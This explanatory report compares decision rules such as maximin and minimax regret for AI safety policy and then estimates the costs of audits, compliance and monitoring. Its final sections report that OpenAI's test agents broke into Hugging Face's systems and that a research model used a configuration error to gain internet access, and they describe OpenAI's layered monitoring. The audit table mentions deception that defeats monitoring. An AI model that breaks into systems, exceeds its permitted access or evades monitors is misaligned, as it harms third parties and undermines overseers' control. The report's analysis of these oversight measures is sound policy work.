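Minimax regret now selects strict limits instead of assurance, even though nobody chooses the halt and the losses from the other actions have not changed. The result is odder still because minimax regret would select assurance over each of the other three actions in a pairwise comparison. Equal weights, maximin and Hurwicz's rule give the same answers as before.

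When someone minimises regret, adding an undesirable option can change their choice among the others. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious defect in 1954. He thought the choice should not depend on such an option, a condition that decision theorists call *independence of irrelevant alternatives*. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that someone who minimises regret therefore has no fixed ranking of actions. An analyst can describe only what that person would choose from each set of available actions.

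Anderson and Zachary worry that, when a public planner compares projects from several firms, one firm could abuse the rule by proposing a project simply to change which of the others wins. In the AI case, a supporter of strict limits has a reason to include the halt among the options. An opponent could respond by proposing a subsidy for faster AI development that loses 200 in the fast branch and 60 in the middle one but brings a net gain of 50 in the slow one. If the subsidy replaced the halt, the largest regrets would be 50 for no new measure, 55 for assurance and 80 for limits, so the rule would choose no new measure.

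Not every added action can change the choice. According to Anderson and Zachary, one of the conditions from which Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret is that a new action cannot change the choice between existing ones if, in every branch, some existing action is at least as good. For example, adding the audit scheme that loses 68, 18 and 8 could not have changed the result. The halt has an effect only because it would be the best action if progress were fast. *Maximin Safety* (2015) concludes that minimax regret is immune to the "decoy effect", in which a clearly inferior product makes a similar one look attractive. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) also uses a condition of this weaker kind in its theory of regret.

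Manski replies to Chernoff that breaking the condition matters only if it harms welfare. He notes that a unique minimax-regret choice is never dominated, so the rule does not lead anyone to an action that is worse everywhere. Amartya Sen replies that context can justify a change of mind. *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales* (Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2002) discusses an example from Luce and Raiffa. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant avoids the steak on a short menu but orders it when frog's legs are also available, because a kitchen that can prepare frog's legs can probably cook steak.

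Sen's argument does little to explain the switch in the loss table, because adding the halt gives no new information about assurance or strict limits and leaves their losses unchanged. Manski's reply is stronger, since both assurance and limits are defensible choices, but it does not answer the worry about manipulation. The decision-maker could partly address that worry by settling the menu before anyone calculates regrets and including only actions the government could really take. This would require an honest estimate of what a halt could achieve. If the halt's loss in the fast branch were 36, the rule would still select assurance, but at 34 it would select strict limits.

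Another possible remedy, defined by Anderson and Zachary, is to measure each action against the median loss in a branch instead of the lowest. In the loss table, assurance then ranks first whether or not the halt is included. Adding other actions could still change the median, so this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

### Choosing with imperfect forecasts

The rules so far use either one exact set of probabilities or none. Forecasts of AI progress are inexact, but they carry some information. Anderson and Zachary describe an intermediate rule. The decision-maker lists the probability assignments worth taking seriously, finds each action's highest expected loss under any of them, and picks the action whose highest expected loss is smallest.

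The earlier panel's estimates of the probability of fast progress run from 5 to 40 per cent. Across that range, the highest expected loss is 52 for no new measure, 35 for assurance and 38 for strict limits, so the rule selects assurance. It would select strict limits only if the highest estimate rose above 50 per cent. If the panel allowed every possible probability, the rule would become maximin.

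*Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) bases the width of the range on the forecaster's record. A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for example, events given a 30 per cent chance happen about 30 per cent of the time. If the forecaster is fully calibrated, the best policy is to act as if the forecast were correct. If there is no guarantee of calibration, a cautious person should fall back on maximin. If the guarantee is partial, the decision-maker considers every reality that fits both the forecast and the guarantee, and prepares for the worst of them.

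The paper shows that a cautious person does not need full calibration. Forecasts only need to be right on average across the occasions that lead to each particular action, a condition called decision calibration. The paper also compares trusting the forecasts of a small neural network, trained on two datasets, with using a cautious rule based on a weaker guarantee. The cautious rule did better when conditions changed in ways that preserved the guarantee, and only slightly worse when they did not.

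These results apply to forecasts that someone can check many times, but transformative AI would arrive only once, so even a good record on short-range predictions does not provide the guarantee that Kiyani and colleagues' results require. Their work supports the general idea of being less cautious when forecasts have passed relevant tests, but nobody can yet calculate how cautious AI policy should be.

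Minimax regret can also perform badly when forecasts are unreliable. In *Globalized Adversarial Regret Optimization*, Kurtz and van Parys (2026) show that the choice with the smallest maximum regret can protect less against the worst case than a "nominal" choice, which treats the forecast as correct. In one case they constructed, a planner must place a service hub before knowing where its customers will be. The site that minimised maximum regret did worse than the nominal site if the forecast was exact, and had a higher worst-case cost for every size of forecasting error. This happened because regret counts missed savings in favourable conditions as heavily as extra costs in bad ones.

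In the loss table, a government that predicts fast progress and trusts the prediction chooses strict limits, with a worst loss of 50. If it minimises regret instead, it chooses assurance, with a worst loss of 65. Compared with strict limits, assurance has a loss 15 higher if the prediction is right, but 15 lower under middle progress and 25 lower under slow progress. Whether the trade is a bad one depends on how seriously the government takes the chance that its forecast is wrong.

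Kurtz and van Parys propose a rule that starts from the forecast and allows for larger and larger errors in it. For each size of error, they measure the gap between an action's worst loss and the lowest worst loss any action could achieve. In its simplest form, the rule selects the action whose largest gap is smallest. The table applies this form to someone who forecasts slow progress.

| Action | Gap if the forecast is right | Gap if progress could be slow or middle | Gap if progress could be slow, middle or fast | Largest gap |
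|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new measure | 0 | 5 | 50 | 50 |
| Assurance programme | 5 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Strict limits | 30 | 15 | 0 | 30 |

This person should choose assurance. Someone who forecasts fast progress should choose strict limits, because limits have the lowest worst-case loss at every size of forecast error. The rule therefore protects each forecaster against their own errors, but it does not make people with opposed forecasts agree.

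### Should AI regulators use maximin?

The law professor Matthew Tokson defends maximin for AI in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (2024), an article for the legal site Lawfare. He argues that if a technology brings a more than trivial risk of catastrophe, policymakers should choose the policy with the best worst-case outcome instead of waiting for better numbers. *AI Snake Oil* objects to restricting freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that governments have long acted on risks they could not quantify, including climate change and pandemics. He adds that, in a recent survey, most AI experts put the chance of human extinction or something equivalent at 10 per cent or more.

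Part of this argument counts against maximin. Tokson argues that the experts' figures are informative because people can estimate the chance of each step towards catastrophe and multiply the results. If he is right, regulators have probabilities to use, and maximin would ignore them by treating a 10 per cent risk and a 0.001 per cent risk alike.

The case for taking some action does not depend on maximin either. In the loss table, assurance has a lower expected loss than doing nothing whenever the chance of fast progress is above 12.5 per cent. Maximin matters mainly in the choice between assurance and strict limits, where it favours strict limits even if fast progress is very unlikely. Tokson's example, a California bill that would have set basic safety requirements for developers of the most powerful models, is closer to assurance than to strict limits.

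The philosopher John Rawls, who used maximin in his theory of justice, thought it suitable only when choosers have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face other options that could lead to outcomes they can hardly accept. Stephen Gardiner later used these conditions to defend environmental precaution, and added that the threats must be realistic.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that regulators sometimes lack probabilities, but he doubts that they can reasonably care little about the gains they give up. Removing the worst risks from AI would mean giving up large improvements in health, income and safety. A society that applied maximin to every possible catastrophe could also spend all its money on the first few and have none left for less extreme but much more likely harms. He thinks maximin makes most sense when one policy's worst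 case is far worse than the other's, their potential gains are not hugely different, and following the rule does not cause very large losses.

By these standards, there is a good case for choosing assurance over doing nothing, because it reduces the worst loss by 35 and never adds more than 5 to the loss. The case for moving from assurance to strict limits is weaker. Limits reduce the worst loss by another 15, but they increase the loss by 15 under middle progress and by 25 under slow progress. Someone could still defend them if society could survive a loss of 50 but not one of 65.

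Tokson concedes that regulation could be unjustified if the lost benefits of innovation outweighed the harm that the regulation prevented. Maximin takes account of such benefits only when they are large enough to create a new worst case. Suppose the 30 units of loss attributed to strict limits in the loss table leave out medical advances that the limits would delay. If the missing benefits are worth more than 15 units in the fast branch, the worst loss from limits rises above 65 and maximin selects assurance. In the slow branch, they could be worth as much as 34 units without changing the choice, because the loss from limits there would still be 64.

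### How each rule depends on the list of branches

Anderson and Zachary argue that worst-case and regret rules often replace an arbitrary set of probabilities with an equally arbitrary choice of a few scenarios. They prove that, under suitable mathematical conditions, at most n + 1 scenarios determine the answer when a planner chooses n continuous quantities. For example, a planner using maximin to set a single safety budget could study fifty scenarios and find that only two determined the amount.

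The table below shows how four changes to the list of branches affect the choice. The first replaces the fast branch with three versions that have identical losses. The second removes the fast branch. The third adds a "hopeless" branch in which AI does 200 units of harm whatever the government does, so the total losses are 200 for no new measure, 205 for assurance and 230 for limits. The fourth adds an "extreme" branch in which the total losses are 300, 250 and 100, in the same order.

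| List of branches | Equal weights | Maximin | Hurwicz, α = 0.5 | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original three | Assurance | Limits | Assurance | Assurance |
| Fast branch split into three | Limits | Limits | Assurance | Assurance |
| Fast branch left out | No new measure or assurance (tie) | Assurance | No new measure or assurance (tie) | No new measure or assurance (tie) |
| Hopeless branch added | Assurance | No new measure | No new measure | Assurance |
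| Extreme branch added | Limits | Limits | Limits | Limits |

Of these rules, only equal weights lets an analyst change the choice just by describing the same future in more detail. Maximin is most vulnerable to the hopeless branch, where no measure reduces the harm. The action with the lowest cost therefore has the smallest worst loss, so a government using maximin would do nothing. Minimax regret avoids this mistake because the 200 units of harm are the same under every action and cancel out, but an extreme branch can still determine the choice if the government's action matters a great deal there.

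Expected loss also depends on which branches are listed, but an unlikely branch has a correspondingly small effect. Someone who starts with a 30 per cent chance of fast progress, 20 per cent of middle and 50 per cent of slow might give the extreme branch a 1 per cent chance and reduce the others in proportion. Their expected losses would be 36.7 for no new measure, 27.3 for assurance and 36.6 for limits, so they would still choose assurance. Under maximin or minimax regret, the extreme branch would have its full effect even if its chance were one in a million.

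People who use those two rules therefore need a standard for leaving branches out, such as Gardiner's requirement that threats be realistic. Applying it means roughly judging how probable a branch is. Dominitz and Manski note that a list of branches that is too short or too long gives the wrong worst case and the wrong maximum regret.

Anderson and Zachary suggest that planners who cannot give exact probabilities might still say that an extreme scenario is less likely than a more central one. This weaker judgement can sometimes be enough. Suppose a government using maximin has added the hopeless branch but judges it no more likely than the fast one. Its highest possible expected loss is then 150 with no new measure, 135 with assurance and 140 with strict limits, so it would fund assurance instead of doing nothing.

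## How does a known, limited cost change the case for a safety measure?

Many proposed AI safety measures have a cost that people can estimate in advance and a benefit that depends on how AI develops. A testing programme has a budget, for example, but nobody knows how much harm it will prevent. A measure has a *bounded cost* if its cost has a known upper limit under every forecast. A decision-maker then knows the most they can lose if the measure turns out to be unnecessary, even without knowing which forecast is right.

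### When each rule favours the measure

In a simple model with two branches, AI does harm L in the bad branch if nobody acts, and no harm in the good branch. A safety measure costs c in both branches and prevents a share e of the harm in the bad one.

| Action | Total loss: bad branch | Total loss: good branch |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | L | 0 |
| Measure | c + (1 − e)L | c |

If eL is less than c, the measure costs more than it could ever save, and doing nothing dominates it. Otherwise the choice depends on the decision rule:

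- *Expected loss.* If the bad branch has probability p, the expected loss is pL without the measure and c + p(1 − e)L with it. The measure is better when p > c/(eL).
- *Maximin.* The largest loss is L without the measure and c + (1 − e)L with it. The measure is better when eL > c.
- *Minimax regret.* Someone who does nothing has a regret of eL − c in the bad branch, and someone who buys the measure has a regret of c in the good branch. The measure is better when c < eL − c, which means eL > 2c.

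The assurance programme fits this pattern in the fast and slow branches of the loss table, with c = 5, L = 100 and e = 0.4, so eL = 40. The last column below gives the highest cost that each rule permits for the same benefit.

| Rule | Result for the programme | Highest acceptable cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | Buy if p is above 12.5% | 40p (12 if p is 30%) |
| Minimax regret | Buy (largest regret 5 against 35) | 20 |
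| Maximin | Buy (largest loss 65 against 100) | 40 |

In this two-branch case, the condition for minimax regret is the same as the condition for expected loss when p is one half, so people who use the regret rule choose as if the bad branch had a 50 per cent chance, even if they don't believe it does. Someone who thinks the chance is 1 per cent would pay at most 0.4 for the programme to minimise expected loss, but up to 20 under minimax regret. Anyone with reasonable evidence that the bad branch is much less likely than 50 per cent has a good reason to reject the regret rule here.

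The upper limit on cost matters because the two rules that ignore probabilities depend on worst cases. Suppose the cost could be anything from 5 to 45. Buying the programme then has a largest regret of 45, against 35 for doing nothing, and a largest loss of 105, against 100, so doing nothing is the better choice under both rules. If the cost had no upper limit, that would be true for any finite benefit. Someone who minimises expected loss needs only the average cost, so an uncertain budget matters less to them.

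A limited cost caps a measure's regret only when the measure is compared with doing nothing. In the full loss table, the programme's regret under fast progress is 15, three times its cost, because strict limits would have led to a smaller loss.

### Buying part of a measure

A funder may be able to buy a fraction z of the programme. If cost and benefit both rise in proportion to z, the regret is (1 − z)(eL − c) in the bad branch, where buying all of it would have been best, and zc in the good branch, where buying none would have been. A larger z reduces the bad-branch regret and increases the good-branch one. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal:

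z = 1 − c/(eL).

For the programme, this gives a fraction of 87.5 per cent and lowers the largest regret from 5 to 4.375. Under the formula, the fraction equals one minus the break-even probability, which is 12.5 per cent here.

Charles Manski derived the same result for a planner who must divide a population between two medical treatments without knowing which is better. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* explains that the share given treatment B should be the largest regret from giving everyone A, divided by the sum of the two treatments' largest regrets. Here that is 35/(35 + 5). Dividing the population means deliberately making both possible mistakes, each on a smaller scale. *Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) applies the rule to missing data and states that the rule assigns everyone to one treatment only if that treatment dominates.

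The other rules give no reason to buy only part of the programme. Under maximin, each extra unit reduces the worst loss, so the funder should buy all of it. Minimising expected loss means buying all or none of it, except at exactly 12.5 per cent, where every fraction is equally good.

Sometimes a split is impossible or unfair. *Econometrics For Decision Making* notes that laws or norms of "equal treatment of equals" can require the same treatment for everyone. A government might struggle, for example, to justify auditing seven AI companies but not an eighth. In such cases, the planner should choose whichever option would have received at least half under the split. The programme's fraction is above one half exactly when eL > 2c, so this rule agrees with the earlier condition.

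*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a formula for the largest regret after the best split between two options, which is the product of their largest regrets divided by the sum. Splitting makes little difference for a low-cost measure and more for a high-cost one. Strict limits cost 30 units and remove 80 units of harm in the fast branch. Leaving out the middle branch, their largest regret against doing nothing is 30. Imposing 62.5 per cent of the limits would reduce it to 18.75, if limits could work in proportion to their strictness.

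That assumption will often be false. If 3 of the programme's 5 units pay for a laboratory that it needs at any size, the best fraction is still 87.5 per cent, but the largest regret falls only from 5 to 4.75. If a smaller programme would miss the one system that does the damage, a funder would probably do better to pay for the full programme.

### When nobody knows how well the measure works

So far we have assumed that the programme removes exactly 40 per cent of the harm. Evaluation of the most capable AI systems is too new for anyone to be sure of such a figure, so we now let e, the fraction of harm removed, be anything from 0 to 0.4. The extremes determine the largest losses and regrets, so three columns are enough.

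| Action | Bad branch, e = 0.4 | Bad branch, e = 0 | Good branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No measure | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Measure | 65 | 105 | 5 |

Under maximin, the programme is now worse than doing nothing, because its worst loss is 105 rather than 100. It is still better under minimax regret, because the largest regret from buying it is 5, if it proves useless, compared with 35 from going without it when it would have worked. Under Hurwicz's rule it is worse at every level of pessimism, because it makes both the best and the worst outcomes 5 units worse. Knowing the cost is therefore not enough to justify the programme under all of these rules when its benefit is unknown.

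Comparing expected losses gives a result between these answers. The programme is worth buying if p times the average value of e is above 5 per cent. If that average is 0.2, the probability of the bad branch must be above 25 per cent, twice the earlier threshold. Suppose a cautious panel has estimates of p that run up to 40 per cent and compares the highest expected losses. It would need to believe that the programme has at least a 31 per cent chance of working fully.

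A measure passes under maximin if the lowest effectiveness that the decision-maker considers possible is above c/L, or 5 per cent, and under minimax regret if the highest is above 2c/L, or 10 per cent. A company selling a worthless but cheap safety product could therefore pass the minimax regret test as long as nobody could rule out that the product removed more than 10 per cent of the harm, and the company would have little reason to let anyone check. Under maximin, a critic can block a good programme by insisting that it might do nothing.

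Both faults are less serious if the range has to fit credible evidence, as Dominitz and Manski recommend for the list of branches. A critic could not then keep zero in the range if repeated trials had shown a benefit, nor could a seller keep 40 per cent in it if the trials had shown none.

The range for e might also extend below zero, because the programme adds to the harm if a company wrongly trusts a clean evaluation. In that case, limiting the budget does not limit the regret from buying. If e could be as low as −0.2, the largest regret from buying is 25, made up of the cost of 5 and 20 units of extra harm. That is still less than 35, the largest regret from not buying. At −0.3 the two are equal, and below that the rule no longer supports buying.

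### The argument from asymmetric costs

People often defend early preparation for advanced AI by arguing that preparing too little would do far more harm than preparing too much. Sarma and colleagues describe what could follow from each. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, developers may release dangerous capabilities without safeguards, and governments may have to improvise rules in a crisis. If it arrives in 2050, the apparent downside of having prepared in the 2020s is that governments built evaluation facilities and trained experts early, and both remain useful.

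Sarma and colleagues' case against safety measures starts with opportunity cost, since money spent on a speculative scenario cannot go to present problems. Premature regulation could also favour large companies over start-ups, restrict open-source development, hamper the use of AI for defence and discourage research. Nobody can count the innovations never attempted. Because these costs are spread out and delayed, the researchers think people give them too little weight compared with a vivid disaster.

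In the two-branch model, the relevant asymmetry is the ratio of the two regrets, r = (eL − c)/c, which is 35/5 = 7 for the programme. The measure reduces expected loss if p > 1/(1 + r), which here is one in eight. A larger asymmetry lowers the required probability, but never to zero, so the argument still depends on a forecast, though only a rough one.

The programme's cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent, not with the total harm from the disaster. A disaster of 100 is 20 times the programme's cost of 5, but if the programme removed only 4 per cent of the harm, it would save 4 and so lose money even in the bad branch.

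The objections about regulation mostly concern the size of c. If discouraged research and other hidden costs raised c from 5 to 15, the required probability would rise from 12.5 to 37.5 per cent. Minimax regret would still favour the measure at 15, but not if c exceeded 20. Large costs that cannot be measured therefore weaken the argument both by raising the required probability and by removing the known limit on which the argument relied.

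Sarma and colleagues still apply the asymmetry to security. They recommend that security policies assume the shorter plausible timelines, because being caught unprepared by a dangerous capability would be substantially worse than building evaluation facilities too early. This is a judgement, since nobody has reliably measured the harm from either mistake, but it is more convincing for evaluation than for AI policy in general. The cost of a laboratory that tests AI systems is limited by its budget, and the laboratory doesn't restrict anyone's research, whereas a law that forbids releasing systems could have most of the hidden costs on the list.

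### How small costs add up

Sarma and colleagues warn that the asymmetry argument "can also justify almost any level of precautionary spending". Forty measures at 5 each would cost 200 in total, twice the harm in the bad branch. Yet each measure could pass every test above if its supporters compared it only with doing nothing.

Suppose all forty address the same danger and each removes 40 per cent of whatever harm the others leave.

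| Number of measures | Total cost | Remaining harm in the bad branch | Total loss: bad | Total loss: good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| 2 | 10 | 36 | 46 | 10 |
| 3 | 15 | 21.6 | 36.6 | 15 |
| 5 | 25 | 7.8 | 32.8 | 25 |
| 40 | 200 | Almost 0 | 200 | 200 |

Even under maximin, a government would stop at five measures, because the sixth would remove only 3.1 units of harm. It would buy two if it minimised expected loss with a 30 per cent chance of the bad branch, or if it used minimax regret to compare all the possible packages at once. If it used minimax regret to consider the measures one at a time, it would buy three, because the third still removes harm worth more than twice its cost. So the order and grouping of decisions can change how much a government spends under minimax regret.

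The result is different if the forty measures address forty separate dangers, at most one of which can occur. Each measure looks worthwhile when compared only with its own danger, because it reduces the loss from 100 to 65. But buying all forty leads to a loss of 260 if one of the dangers occurs and 200 if none does. Buying nothing leads to losses of 100 and 0, so it is better in both cases.

If all forty dangers could occur together, the worst loss would be 4,000 without the measures and 2,600 with them, so maximin would support the whole package, as would minimax regret. But if each danger had an independent 1 per cent chance, the package would prevent an expected 16 units of harm at a cost of 200. Reviewing the package as a whole is enough to show the waste when the dangers overlap or exclude one another, but when they are separate and merely improbable, someone has to estimate how likely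 each one is.

### Losses without a limit

Some people think advanced AI could kill everyone or permanently end human control of the future, and they doubt that any finite number can represent the loss. As L grows, each of the three conditions becomes easier to meet. With L at 1 million, the programme reduces expected loss if the probability of the bad branch is above 1 in 80,000.

Now suppose the losses across the listed branches have no upper limit. Maximin cannot rank the programme against doing nothing, because neither has a largest loss. Minimax regret favours the programme, because the regret from buying it is at most 5 while the regret from doing nothing is unlimited. The same reasoning would support the programme at any finite price. It would also favour strict limits over the programme, because they remove a larger share of the harm, and would then favour any measure that removed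 an even larger share over strict limits.

Whether the expected loss is finite depends on how fast the probabilities shrink as the losses grow. If a loss ten times as large is always a hundred times less likely, the expected loss is finite. If it is only ten times less likely, each tenfold increase in the size of the loss adds the same amount to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. The expected saving from the programme is then also infinite and exceeds any price.

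Evidence from past cases can't supply the missing limit. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* shows that data on some outcomes limit the overall average only if the unobserved outcomes are also limited. If evaluators had measured the harm from 90 per cent of AI systems, and no system could cause more than 100 units, they would know the average harm to within 10 units. Without that maximum, they could not put an upper limit on the average.

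Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that fat tails are hard to avoid. His "dismal theorem" assumes that a society must estimate the scale of possible shocks to its consumption from a finite number of observations. If it knew the scale, the shocks might follow a bell curve, under which extreme events are vanishingly rare. Because it doesn't, it must allow for a scale much larger than the data suggest, which makes extreme events more likely. Their probability then falls only as a power of their size, while the value of an extra unit of consumption in such a disaster rises exponentially. The value of protecting future consumption therefore grows without limit as the worst possible outcome approaches total ruin.

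To get a finite answer, Weitzman imposes a minimum level of consumption. He links it to a number λ, which measures how much extra consumption would compensate people for a small added chance of catastrophe. With his utility function and a standard degree of risk aversion, the share of consumption that society would give up to avoid a catastrophe of probability q is

qλ/(1 + qλ).

He takes q = 0.5 per cent and λ = 1,000, which gives 83 per cent. The formula gives 33 per cent if λ is 100, roughly the usual estimate for an individual life, and 98 per cent if λ is 10,000. Nobody knows the right λ for the survival of civilisation. As Weitzman says, cutting off the tail removes the infinity, but the answer then depends on where someone chose to cut.

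He calls the theorem a "generalized precautionary principle" and leaves open whether it would "freeze all progress" if people took it too literally. His short list of risks that might be comparable to climate change includes "runaway computer systems", though he considers climate change the most worrying.

William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, a point he developed in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010). For it to hold, welfare must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and very low consumption must be likely enough. In his simplified version, the probability density of a very low consumption level x is proportional to x^k, and α measures risk aversion. Expected welfare is finite if k + 2 > α, so it is finite when k = 1.5 and α = 2.5 but not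 when k = 1 and α = 3.5.

Nordhaus also thought the welfare assumption unrealistic. Under it, a society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when avoiding them would be ruinously expensive. Weitzman had already answered this kind of criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), pointing out that Nordhaus used the same family of welfare functions in his own climate models, so if they gave absurd results for extreme losses, the models' reassuring results were fragile too.

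Both have a point. The asteroid example is a strong reason not to base policy on an infinite loss, but it does not show which finite loss to use instead.

Nordhaus's other objection, that the theorem does not include policy, matters more for choosing between measures. Harm that no policy can prevent, as in the earlier "hopeless" branch, is no reason to prefer one measure to another. An advocate of an AI safety measure must therefore show that it would make the extreme outcome less likely or less severe. The measure could also create extreme risks of its own. Weitzman raises this possibility for nuclear power and geoengineering, and strict limits on AI could create such risks if they moved development to a less careful country.

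Nordhaus suggests a practical way to check whether the most extreme cases control a decision, using the example of building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners work out the safe distance from the fault for earthquakes with at least a 1 per cent chance each year, then repeat the calculation with thresholds of 0.1 per cent, 0.01 per cent and so on. The most extreme cases control the decision if the distance keeps growing, but not if it levels off.

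The same check separates cheap AI measures from expensive ones. Suppose the bad branch has a 1 per cent chance. The assurance programme then reduces expected loss whenever L is above 1,250. Moving from the programme to strict limits, which costs 25 more and removes another 40 per cent of the harm, is worthwhile above 6,250. Spending a further 100 to remove another tenth is worthwhile above 100,000. People who disagree about whether L is 10,000 or 10 million can therefore agree to fund the programme, but not on how much more to spend.

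## What do AI assurance and safety measures cost, and are the costs limited?

The assurance programme in the loss table costs 5 units in every branch, and much of the case for it depends on that cost having an upper limit. Real safety measures can impose four kinds of cost: staff pay, extra computing power for safeguards, delays to training and releases, and useful work that never happens. A decision-maker can limit staff pay in advance far more easily than the loss of useful work.

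### Audit prices

Independent audits have the clearest prices. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit for developers of "frontier" AI (general-purpose systems no more than about a year behind the best in existence). At each higher level, auditors see more of the company and rely less on its unverified claims.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they could still miss | Rough price |
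|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | One system, mostly tested from outside for a few weeks or months, and selected documents | Abilities that only skilled testers can draw out; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | One or more systems, with partial access to their internals, for months; training and testing records; staff interviews | Problems outside the samples; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
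| 3 (high) | All models and any company decision, with continuous monitoring over several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself; tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | The same, plus hardware checks, tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections by independent teams | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

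First-level auditors might test a system for three weeks and report no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Second-level auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Third-level auditors could confirm that the company has not hidden any training run above an agreed size. Brundage and colleagues think the fourth level might eventually be necessary to verify an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

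The cheaper audits can assess one system accurately but miss other risks at the company. Auditors might test a public product while staff use a riskier model internally, or the company might give the product a new tool the day after the audit ends.

Brundage and colleagues describe their prices as loose estimates "with very high uncertainty". In January 2026 they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They expected the second by the middle of the year, and thought the third might follow in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027 if large investments began soon. The prices for the top two levels are therefore guesses about a service that nobody could yet provide. Several of the researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, which gives them relevant experience but also an interest in audits looking affordable.

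Even if the true prices were ten times higher, they would be small beside a leading developer's other spending. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* (2026), Anthropic's operating expenses were $12.65 billion in 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) gives $8.95 billion for compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, when revenue was $16.3 billion. Compute and infrastructure spending in that half-year averaged about $2 million an hour, so a second-level audit at $1 million would cost about as much as half an hour of it.

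A contract can cap the price of one audit, but the total cost is harder to predict because a company may have many models and an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues expect automation to reduce costs, but they also say that auditors may need more computing power as the stakes rise, which could cancel the saving. A government can still cap its spending by fixing the budget, though this also limits what the auditors can examine. For example, a budget of $5 million a year per company would come to $60 million a year for twelve companies.

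### The cost of complying with the law

Estimates of legal compliance costs are harder to apply to the largest developers. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate by Laurer and colleagues that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17 per cent of an AI system's total cost, and another estimate of up to €400,000 for some types of system. €400,000 is 17 per cent of the cost of a system priced at about €2.4 million, while leading developers spend billions. Applying the 17 per cent to Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses would give over $2 billion, thousands of times the price of a first-level audit. Neither estimate is a safe upper limit for a company of that size.

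High compliance costs can also make the EU AI Act less effective. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) argues that these costs encourage companies to avoid as many of the Act's requirements as they can, while its penalties, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of global revenue, encourage them to stay within the letter of the law. A company might then pay for lawyers and paperwork that do little to improve safety.

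Fines cost the company money, but for society they are mostly a transfer, because the government receives the money. A loss table that measures harm to everyone should therefore exclude them, though their size still affects whether companies comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) notes that California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own published safety framework. The maximum fine is no more than the price of a second-level audit, and it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

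### Computing overhead

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then expanded the automatic monitoring of its own systems, which it describes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Cheap detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (fragment of text) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If a serious security breach seems likely, the system alerts staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

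OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors, though the figure varies a great deal between tasks. Inference is the computing needed to run a model rather than to adjust it. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so the estimate does not imply that its whole computing bill rises by a fifth. The August post does not give the size of the monitored part.

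The sum could still be much larger than the price of an audit. If a company with Anthropic's bills monitored a tenth of its computing, a 20 per cent overhead would come to about $180 million in half a year. The cost also grows with use. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes extending this kind of monitoring to all customer use of the Astra model that involves tools, "with significant compute cost". A growing business can fairly easily afford a 20 per cent overhead, since its revenue should grow too, but that percentage doesn't limit the cost in dollars.

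Economists and AI developers disagree about whether even the percentage will stay low. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models an economy in which the cost of automating a task falls as computing gets cheaper, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time. If AI does ten times as much work and each piece still needs the same amount of human checking, the checking costs ten times as much. Companies then have a growing incentive to use unchecked work.

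AI could do the checking, and OpenAI expects its models to do most of its security work soon. Catalini and colleagues warn that this can create false confidence, because the AI checking the work may have the same blind spots as the AI that produced it. Their paper presents a theoretical model and does not measure how often this happens. If AI checkers prove reliable, the cost of assurance could stay close to a fixed share of computing. If they don't, developers will have to pay for much more human checking or accept weaker assurance.

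### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI interrupted its work several times in 2026. The table lists those interruptions whose approximate length the company has disclosed. Reinforcement learning is a training stage that rewards a model for successful actions.

| Interruption | What stopped or slowed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face break-in | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
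| Same period | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer than two weeks, until 28 August |
| From 7 August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Several weeks |
| From 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days |

The first three come from the August post and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The fourth came after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that the fourth ended on 1 October.

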